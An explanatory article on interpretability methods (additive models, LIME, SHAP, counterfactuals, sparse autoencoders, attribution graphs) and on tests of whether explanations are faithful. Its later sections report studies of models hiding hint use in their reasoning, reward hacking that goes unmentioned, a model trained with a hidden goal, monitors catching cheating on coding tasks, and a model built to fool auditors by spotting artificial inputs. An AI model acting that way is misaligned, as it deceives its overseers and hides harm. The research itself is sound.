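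Whether the term is an error depends on how people use the model. In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unedited model good for health insurers, who want to predict deaths under the usual treatment. But the model needs repair before anyone uses it to choose the treatment.

A readable form also helps less as a model grows. Caruana and colleagues trained a second GA²M to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It matched the accuracy of boosted trees (both had an AUC of 0.78) but had more than 4,000 terms. Nobody could check them all carefully, so the researchers sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a particular patient's risk. Sorting them this way can explain one prediction well, but a strange rule about rare patients can still go unnoticed.

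### Rudin's case against the trade-off

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019) that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "a myth". She says complex models often do little better than simple ones if the features are structured and meaningful. A readable model also helps analysts find faults in their data, as with the heart rates, so the next version may be more accurate. Rudin therefore wants people to build readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of approximating an opaque model with a simpler one.

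One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It may draw on more than 130 pieces of information, and its maker keeps the formula secret. An algorithm called CORELS, which Rudin helped develop, produced a short list of rules that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

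The theoretical part of the argument is that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The *Rashomon set* contains every model whose error is close to the lowest achievable:

R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here L(f) is the average error of model f, f* is the most accurate model, and ε is the extra error we are willing to accept. If the set of models with error at most L(f*) + ε is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can understand. The set is likely to be large when chance strongly affects the outcome, as it does with reoffending, because no model can then be much more accurate than the others.

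By this argument, a readable model is likely to exist but not guaranteed, and somebody still has to find it. The argument also applies to choosing between models with different errors. If deleting the asthma term lowers measured accuracy by less than ε, the repaired model is also in the set, and a hospital can choose it without losing much accuracy.

The variety of equally accurate models also makes readable models harder to interpret. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) found that different methods of fitting additive models could produce contradictory curves with equal accuracy. A curve shows exactly what one model does, but another model that predicts just as well might show the opposite. The paper also found that models using only a few features sometimes missed patterns and treated rare groups unfairly. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025)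 treats the variety of models as a chance to give each user the version they find easiest to read.

### Additive models against the best opaque ones

Some broad comparisons support Rudin. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), an older study of many public datasets found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, though the remaining gap could still matter a great deal in a hospital. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024), Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

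A larger and more recent test gives less favourable results. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a public ranking, kept up to date, of methods tested on 51 real datasets selected from 1,053 candidates. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, with the score of a standard random forest (an average of many decision trees) fixed at 1,000. A method with a 400-point lead over another should win about 91% of their comparisons. The additive model in the ranking is the explainable boosting machine (EBM), the current version of Caruana's method.

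The October 2026 scores below come from Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*. The win rates follow from the scores. The last column shows how much lower the error of each dataset's best method was on average.

| Method | Type | Elo | How often the EBM should win | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Kumo-Tabular** | Foundation model | 1,957 | 2% | 4.4% |
| **TabPFN-3.5** | Foundation model | 1,859 | 3% | 7.6% |
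| **LightGBM** | Boosted trees | 1,411 | 29% | 17.1% |
| **XGBoost** | Boosted trees | 1,359 | 35% | 17.8% |
| **EBM** | Additive | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| **Linear model** | Linear | 988 | 82% | 33.8% |

The last four scores are for blends of several tuned versions. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than a blend, scored 1,220.

The EBM is usually slightly less accurate than boosted trees. Judging by the last column, its error is very roughly 4% higher than LightGBM's. The benchmark measures error differently for each type of task, so this doesn't mean 4% more wrong decisions. The EBM should beat LightGBM about a third of the time when predicting categories and about a ninth of the time when predicting numbers, though the second figure is uncertain because only 13 of the datasets involve predicting numbers.

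The foundation models are a greater challenge to Rudin's claim. Each is a large neural network trained on many other tables, often artificial ones. It reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the rest without further training. When TabArena began in 2025, such models led only on small datasets. They now lead overall, and the EBM's error is roughly 20% higher than Kumo-Tabular's. Choosing a readable model therefore means giving up more accuracy than before, even though additive models haven't become worse.

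Additive models did better in a study of smaller datasets. Jia, Singh and colleagues (2026), including Caruana, used tables with fewer than 2,000 rows and 10 features in *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models*. When they ranked six models by how well they predicted numbers, the EBM had an average rank of 2.26, ahead of XGBoost at 3.30 but behind an older version of TabPFN at 1.63. To build this EBM, the researchers used TabPFN to identify four combinations of features worth including, then fitted an additive model with those terms. They therefore used an opaque model to help build a readable one, although some of the combinations could involve three features, which are harder to plot than two.

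Readable models can also take more work to build. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Methods that aimed for especially compact models took much longer to train. EBMs and a method that searches for formulas predicted numbers best, but no method was consistently best for yes-or-no outcomes. A dataset's characteristics also didn't reliably predict which method would suit it, so a user may have to try several.

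Rankings like TabArena can miss AI-specific errors. TabArena includes only datasets for which a random split into training and test rows was appropriate, so the test rows resemble the training rows. On data like the pneumonia records, a model would score higher for learning the asthma rule. A higher-ranked model therefore won't necessarily make fewer harmful decisions in a hospital. However, the readable model also learned the rule, and it is safer only after someone has corrected it.

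### Images and language

Additive models don't suit photographs, whose features are single pixels. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues offered an alternative in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One network scores a picture on concepts that people have named, such as wing colour or beak shape. A second model takes only those scores as input and predicts the bird's species. A user can check the scores and, if the first network has labelled a black wing brown, correct the error and get a new prediction.

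The accuracy cost depended on the task. When identifying 200 bird species using 112 concepts, the bottleneck models got 20% to 24% of pictures wrong, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. When grading arthritis in knee X-rays, they were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. When the researchers changed the backgrounds behind the birds, the ordinary network's error rose to about 63% and the bottleneck models' to about 50%, probably because the ordinary network had relied more on the scenery. As with asthma, the model that scored best on familiar data relied on something that didn't hold elsewhere.

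People had to label the concepts for these experiments, which is expensive. Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) by having a language model propose the concepts. On ImageNet, their model was right 72% of the time, against 76% for the ordinary network. But Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that concept scores can carry extra information about the answer, so a score labelled "wing colour" may partly encode the species. A user who trusted the label would then misunderstand the prediction.

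For language, researchers have tried to make the network itself simpler. Chatbots run on transformers, networks in which each unit normally connects to thousands of others and takes part in many unrelated calculations. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers while forcing most of the connection weights to zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the same type of mark that opened it, they then removed every part of the network that the task didn't need. The remaining circuit was sometimes small enough to trace by hand. In the quotation-mark circuit, one unit detects a quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. A later step copies the type to the place where the quotation must close.

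Setting more weights to zero made the models easier to understand but less capable. Making the models larger reduced this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. For comparison, GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, had 175 billion weights.

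Later work has made the small models easier to understand but has not removed that limit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the remaining weights have an understandable role of their own, far more than in ordinary transformers. But *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists the size limit and the high cost of training as unsolved problems. Nobody has yet shown that this approach can produce a readable model as capable as a modern chatbot.

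A less ambitious aim is to make a model's written solutions easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained a strong language model to solve school maths problems in a way a much weaker model could follow. The strong model earned rewards in one role for correct solutions that convinced the weaker model, and in another for convincing but wrong solutions, which gave the weaker model practice at spotting mistakes. The correct solutions also became easier for people to check under time pressure.

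This training raised accuracy only about half as much as rewarding correct answers alone did. Kirchner and colleagues call the difference a "legibility tax". The resulting legibility is also narrower than intelligibility in Weld and Bansal's sense. A clear solution helps a reader check one answer, but it doesn't let them predict how the model would respond to a changed question, and the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer.

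## How are opaque models explained, and do the explanations match the model?

Readable models can't yet do the work of a chatbot or an image recogniser, so people who want to understand those systems need post-hoc explanations. Weld and Bansal write that a full trace of a network with millions of units is too complex for anyone to follow, but any simplification makes the explanation less faithful to the model.

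A simplified explanation may leave out the behavior that matters most. In the running example of 1,000 cases, the AI made 25 errors that the person avoided. A simple rule could match the AI's output in the other 975 cases but give the right answer in those 25. The rule would be 97.5% faithful to the AI, yet someone who studied it would not see any of the new errors.

A *local* explanation is simpler because it covers only a single output, as when a doctor gives the reasons for one diagnosis instead of everything they know about medicine. Even a local explanation depends on what comparison the user has in mind. In Weld and Bansal's example, a program identifies a picture as an indigo bunting, a blue bird. The colour explains why it didn't choose a chickadee, but a user who wonders why it didn't choose a pair of denim trousers needs to hear about the wings and beak. The main explanation methods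 make different comparisons, so they can explain the same output differently without any of them being wrong.

### LIME: fitting a simple model around one case

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", works on any model that a user can run, even a secret one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the method, which has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of a picture.
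2. Make thousands of variants by removing parts at random.
3. Run the opaque model on every variant and record the outputs.
4. Give each variant a weight, which is higher the closer the variant is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model to the outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts, and show the user the result.

The last step looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

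where f(z) is the opaque model's output for variant z. The weight π(z) is exp(−D² / σ²), where D is the variant's distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.

LIME shows which parts of an input most affect a model's output for similar inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted online messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The classifier was right on 94% of test messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would have been much less reliable on messages from other sources.

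The explanation can change depending on how the user divides the input, what they put in place of a missing part, how many parts they show and how wide they make the neighbourhood. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour covers the whole image. The variants are also random, so a second run may give a different explanation. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook such sources of uncertainty.

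The width of the neighbourhood can reverse the result. Suppose a lender's model gives the lowest risk score to people who have lived at one address for ten years, and adds a point for every year above or below ten. It refuses a borrower who has lived at one address for 12 years. If LIME uses only variants between 11 and 13 years, its line rises by one point a year, so a long stay appears to count against the borrower. If it gives equal weight to variants spread evenly from 0 to 15 years, the line falls by about half a point a year, and a long stay appears to help. Only the narrow neighbourhood reveals the strange rule behind the refusal. LIME can report how well its line fits the variants, and the second line's poor fit would warn the user, but only if the user sees it.

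### Shapley values: dividing up a prediction

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a shared cost or payoff among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used them as the basis for SHAP, a popular method that treats a model's features as the players. SHAP takes the difference between the actual output and a typical one and divides it among the features.

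Suppose a lender's model scores applications out of 100, and an applicant has a low income and a large debt:

| Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Typical | 50 |
| Applicant's | Typical | 40 |
| Typical | Applicant's | 50 |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 20 |

We have to divide a 30-point drop in the score between the applicant's income and debt. If we put in the income first, the score falls by 10, and putting in the debt then lowers it by another 20. If we put in the debt first, the score doesn't change, and putting in the income then lowers it by 30. Each feature's Shapley value is its average effect over the two orders, which is −20 for income and −10 for debt.

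For n features, the value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the result.

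Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the values add up to the difference they explain, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's value never falls when a change to the model makes that feature contribute more. But a feature's Shapley value isn't necessarily the amount the output would change if the feature changed. The applicant might take the −10 for debt to mean that a typical debt would add 10 points to their score, but it would add 20, raising the score from 20 to 40.

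Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone who sees only the SHAP values may do no better than guessing whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Even a feature with a SHAP value of zero may affect the output. The proof is about the worst case, but they also found failures on eight standard datasets. They suggest changing the feature and running the model again, which can work better than a complicated explanation.

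The result also depends on what counts as "typical". *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares different versions of the method. One version fills in the unknown features using only records that match the known ones. In an experiment on diabetes data, the model used three of ten features, but this version also attributed part of the prediction to the other seven. A lender that had removed race from its model could therefore still find race in the explanation. Another version, which fills in fixed reference values instead, correctly gave those seven features zero.

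However, swapping in values can create records of people who couldn't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built a model that used race to score real defendants' records but switched to a harmless rule when it detected artificial ones. LIME and SHAP often attributed the model's decisions to the harmless rule. A company could use the same trick to hide discrimination from an auditor.

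Similar people can also get very different Shapley values. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) compares a patient with the 50 most similar patients in the data. Age raised the prediction for some and lowered it for others, even among patients of almost the same age, so a single patient's explanation would be a poor guide to how the model treats age. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) collects other cases in which SHAP is misleading about which features matter most.

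Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, argue that the problem is more with the models than with the explanation methods. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat other cases. For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP values rule out nothing, because trees with the same values for one case can give any outputs on a sample of others. The same values become informative if the user knows that the tree has only a few levels. Local explanations are therefore most useful when a model is fairly simple, or when its maker can guarantee that it treats similar cases similarly.

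### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a person with an income of £30,000 whose loan application fails. The explanation is that the lender would have offered the loan if the person's income had been £45,000. This answers one of the what-if questions in Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility, and the applicant doesn't have to understand the model.

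To find a counterfactual, a program searches for an input x′ that is close to the original x but produces the desired output y′. It minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where d measures the distance between the two inputs. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′.

There is no single way to measure how close two inputs are when their features have different units. Wachter and colleagues trained a network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. They then looked for the smallest change to these inputs that would turn a student's above-average prediction into an average one. With a plain measure of distance, the answer for one student was to lower the earlier grade average from 3.7 to −1.6, which is impossible, and leave the exam score almost unchanged. With the same network but a distance adjusted for how much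 each feature normally varies, the answer was a grade average of 3.5 and an exam score of 33 instead of 48.

Even when a counterfactual explanation names a possible change, that change may not match any action a person can take. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a lender that considers income and time in the current job. An applicant who learns that a higher income would have been enough might move to a better-paid job, then be rejected again because they have not been in the new job long enough. An applicant who waits for a raise might need less extra income than the explanation suggested, because their time in the job also increases. The lender may also have changed its model by the time the applicant reapplies.

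A decision also has many possible counterfactuals, and the lender chooses which to give. For Black students, the law-school program's counterfactuals changed their race to white, which was clear evidence that the network used race. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that mentions only income doesn't show that race was irrelevant.

For images, the nearest counterfactual is often useless as an explanation. The smallest change that switches the classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon" may be too faint for anyone to see, so the search produces an adversarial image like those of Szegedy and colleagues. Such a change shows that the classifier is fragile, but not which features it normally uses to recognize a panda.

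### Looking inside a network

LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals can work from inputs and outputs alone. Other methods examine a network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce while processing an input.

#### Concept vectors

In 2017 Been Kim and colleagues introduced a way to test whether a network uses a concept that people can name. To find out whether stripes help it recognise zebras, a researcher collects pictures of stripes and random pictures, and records the activations for both at one layer of the network. A simple classifier then finds the direction that best separates the two sets of activations, called the concept vector. For each zebra picture, the researcher calculates whether moving the activations slightly in that direction would raise the "zebra" score. If it would for 90% of the pictures, the concept scores 0.9.

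This is easier to use than a list of pixels, and it covers a whole class of pictures instead of one. However, the researcher has to think of the concept first. The vector may also capture something else that the example pictures have in common. If most of the striped objects are fabrics, for instance, it may partly represent cloth.

#### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without a list from people. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations at one point in a model as a combination of *features*, which here means recurring patterns of activity. It can choose from millions of features but should use only a few at a time. In a common version, training minimises

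‖a − â‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

where a is the original set of activations, â is the reconstruction and the fᵢ are the strengths of the features. The first term rewards faithfulness and the second rewards simplicity, so λ sets the balance between the two goals that Weld and Bansal say are in conflict.

Researchers guess what a feature represents by looking at the text or images that activate it most, and can then test the guess by changing the feature's strength. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they turned it up far enough, the model described itself as the bridge.

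Both Anthropic and OpenAI have reported how much these methods miss. Templeton and colleagues' largest autoencoder had 34 million features, and its reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations at one layer. Claude could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The same year, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they ran GPT-4 on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, it performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

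#### Attribution graphs

A list of features doesn't show how a model uses them, so researchers draw an attribution graph, which traces how features activate one another between a prompt and the output. They first replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute made of features. Then they run the modified model on one prompt, calculate how strongly each feature affects later ones, and remove the weak links.

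Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". To check this, they replaced the Texas features in the original model with ones for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is much stronger evidence than a plausible graph alone, because the experiment changed the model itself.

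The method gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic said that even for short, simple prompts the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that a person could need several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. The graphs also didn't explain how the model decides which earlier words to use. The one-quarter figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the method explains, because the researchers chose the prompts and published the successful cases.

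#### Where this work stands

Laboratories disagree about how far to pursue a complete account of a model. In March 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a *probe*, a much simpler method that trains a small classifier directly on the model's activations. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority. Its leader, Neel Nanda, explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* why the team moved towards tasks on current models where researchers can measure success.

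Anthropic still uses autoencoders. The May edition of its *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a study of how to predict which features will change a model's behaviour when turned up. This is necessary because a feature may activate in response to a topic without having much effect on the output. The June edition describes autoencoders as a valuable tool and introduces a new version, though Anthropic asks readers to treat these updates as preliminary. The introduction to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the team publishes its work, says of large language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

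### Can a model explain itself in words?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this explanation may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

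Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured such gaps in 2025. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a note that a professor favoured option C. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Unfaithful accounts tended to be longer than faithful ones. The researchers also trained a model in settings where exploiting a flaw earned rewards. In most of these settings, it mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of cases.

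Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. Young used 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. The five types of written hint changed the models' answers in 10,276 cases, and another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint:

| Hint | Changed answers | Acknowledged |
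|---|---|---|
| **The model gave this answer before** | 650 | 35.5% |
| **A Stanford professor believes this answer** | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| **The question's metadata include this answer** | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| **The automatic grader expects this answer** | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| **This answer comes from unauthorised access to the key** | 3,232 | 79.4% |

The average was 69.7%, and individual models ranged from 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). Larger models were not consistently more faithful.

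These results don't show that models have become more honest since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in the earlier one, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit and the standard for acknowledging them was looser. The rate for the professor hint also rose from 53.9% to 97.3% when Young used a scoring method that first searched for key phrases. The models almost always mentioned the professor, but often didn't present the professor's opinion as the reason for their answer. Young also assumed that the hint caused every switch to the hinted answer, although a model may change its answer for other reasons.

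People who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress this information, but final answers may also omit the hint because they are short.

Asking a model to explain its answer does not reliably reveal how it reached that answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which a model denied seeing any hint although its answer depended on one. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* that models are also poor at giving counterfactuals for their own decisions. They had seven models make simple predictions, such as whether a house would cost more than $1.5 million, and then asked each model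 what change would have reversed its prediction. The suggested changes nearly always reversed the prediction but were far larger than necessary. To get a higher price, OpenAI's o3 proposed the biggest house allowed in 46% of cases.

When Mayne and colleagues asked models for the smallest change that would alter their predictions, the models usually suggested changes that were too small. On predictions of people's income, the share of suggestions that worked fell from 97% to 36%. A loan applicant who followed such advice could make every suggested change and still be refused. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

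In October 2025 Anthropic reported evidence that models can sometimes notice their own internal states. Researchers planted a concept in a model's activations and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, correctly identified the concept about 20% of the time, which is too rarely for users to depend on such reports.

### Which methods could reveal a strange error before it happens?

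People often use explanations to investigate failures they have already found. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), an analyst first collects messages that a phishing detector misclassified, then uses SHAP to see which words contributed to the errors. The explanation may help engineers fix the detector.

The same tools can warn of a problem when used on outputs that look right. LIME showed that "Posting" was important to the message classifier while the classifier was still scoring 94%. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend explaining a small, varied set of cases before relying on a model, but a small set is unlikely to include a rare failure. If engineers had explained why a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, they would probably have learned about the flashing lights and the stop sign, but would have had no reason to learn that the software might later decide the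 car was in the bus's way.

A counterfactual search is more promising because it creates new cases. A lender could take applications that its model accepts and look for small changes that lead to a refusal. If adding two years at the same address led to a refusal, the lender would discover this strange rule before it harmed anyone. A person still has to recognise that the change shouldn't matter. For images, the search may mostly return faint patterns that would never occur by chance.

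Researchers can use concept vectors to test for a fault before it causes harm, but only if someone already suspects it. Sparse autoencoders could reveal a fault that nobody had thought of. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, four teams examined a model that had been trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three teams found the goal, partly with evidence from an autoencoder, but they could also study the training data and knew there was something to find. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, failed. With real systems, an autoencoder's incomplete reconstruction is a serious problem, because a rare error may depend on a feature that the autoencoder never learned.

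A system that works in steps often writes down a plan before it acts, so its written reasoning can give a warning shortly before an error. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that, by reading such plans, a second model could catch many attempts to cheat on programming tasks. Written reasoning can therefore be useful without being completely faithful, especially when a task is too hard for a model to do without writing anything down. But a monitor that reads only the text will miss influences that don't appear in it.

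Internal activations may reveal some of those influences even earlier. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Before the model had written a word, the probes did as well as a language model that read all of its reasoning, and they did better when applied after the reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues translated the activations at each step into words to show where the written reasoning becomes unfaithful. Both methods learn from examples of known problems, so they may not recognise a new kind of error.

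## How do researchers test whether an explanation is any good?

LIME, SHAP and a chatbot's own account of its reasoning can give three different explanations of the same output, and usually nobody knows the true one. Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly, and the same explanation can pass one test and fail another. Some tests check whether an explanation depends on the model at all, and others check whether it helps people do a task.

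### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* sorts these tests into three levels:

- *Real tasks with real users.* Doctors might diagnose patients with and without a model's explanations. This shows directly whether the explanations help with that job, but it is slow and expensive, and the result may not hold for a different job.
- *Simplified tasks with people.* Volunteers might choose the better of two explanations or predict what the model will do. Researchers can recruit more people and control conditions such as time pressure, but someone who can predict a model's output won't necessarily make better diagnoses with it.
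- *Proxy measures without people.* A formula stands in for quality, for example by counting the rules in a list. Such a measure can cover thousands of cases, but it can't show that anyone understands the explanation. The paper recommends it mainly when experiments with people have already validated the type of model, when a method is still immature or when such experiments would be unethical.

Ideally, researchers would use results from real tasks to decide which simplified tasks and formulas to trust. But *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, notes that researchers in that field rarely test explanations on real tasks. Most of the evidence comes from simplified tasks and formulas.

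### Removing features and scrambling the model

Researchers can test an explanation by removing the features it credits, since the output should change if those features produced it. Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% chance of being favourable, and the explanation credits the words "superb" and "moving". If the figure falls to 35% without those two words, they probably mattered. Researchers can also keep only those two words. If the model still gives 85%, the words were almost enough by themselves to produce the original figure.

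When researchers remove the words that an explanation marks as important from a review, the model's output may change just because the review is now unlike anything the model learned from. In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues addressed this by removing the supposedly important pixels from the training pictures as well as the test pictures, then retraining the network. If an explanation method had found the right pixels, the new network should have been much less accurate. Several popular methods did no better than choosing pixels at random. However, the retrained network may rely on pixels that the original ignored, so this is a less direct test of the original.

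Researchers can also change the model and keep the input the same. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the pixels that supposedly most influenced a network's output. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the maps before and after. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change.

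They also shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network could only guess the labels of new pictures, so its maps should have looked different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

The simplest maps, which show how much a small change to each pixel would affect the output, changed in both tests. But scrambling the weights barely changed the maps from *guided backpropagation*, a popular method that produces sharper maps. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without any training. With two other methods, a bird was still recognisable in the map after much of the network was randomised, although the pattern of positive and negative contributions had changed almost immediately. A map can therefore look convincing without showing anything the network has learned.

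The result of a scrambling test also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the correct label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed this modified test. It may have failed the original test partly because a photograph of a single bird has little else to highlight. A method can also pass without being faithful, since its maps can change with the weights and still be wrong.

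### Planting a known flaw

When researchers have no correct explanation to compare against, they can train a model to rely on a clue they chose. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a hospital tag to the training X-rays of hands from children before puberty. The network learned to treat the tag as a sign of that age group. The researchers counted a network as flawed only if adding the tag to other X-rays switched its answer to that group more than 85% of the time. In other versions, the false clue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

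When the researchers used X-rays with the tag, saliency maps highlighted it fairly well. Depending on the method, their similarity to an ideal map was 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from a network that did not use the tag still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag was weak evidence of a flaw. The methods had trouble revealing the blur even when the researchers knew about it.

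Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. Some participants were told about possible false clues and the others were not. The table gives the median answer, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
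|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| **Saliency map** | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| **Concept scores** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Influential training pictures** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the flawed model's median rating from 4 to 3, which isn't a clear rejection. The median fell below the midpoint only when people had been warned and saw scores for named concepts, including the false clue. A warning without an explanation didn't help, and made people more doubtful of the sound model.

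*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some methods may reveal a flaw nobody suspected. It measures how far explanations from flawed and sound models differ. But this difference may be useless to someone who has only the flawed model and doesn't know what a sound model's explanations would look like.

### Can people predict what the model will do?

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people understand a model by asking them to predict the model's outputs before and after seeing the explanation. In many early experiments, the explanation revealed the output. A LIME explanation, for example, includes the probability the model assigned, so readers can usually tell what the output was.

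In their experiment with students, Hase and Bansal avoided this by explaining some cases and testing people on others. The students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for up to 32 new ones. They then studied the first 16 again, this time with explanations, and repeated their predictions. The model was wrong in half of the test cases, so students could not score well just by working out the right answer and assuming that the model would give it too. In a second test, the students predicted the model's outputs for edited inputs.

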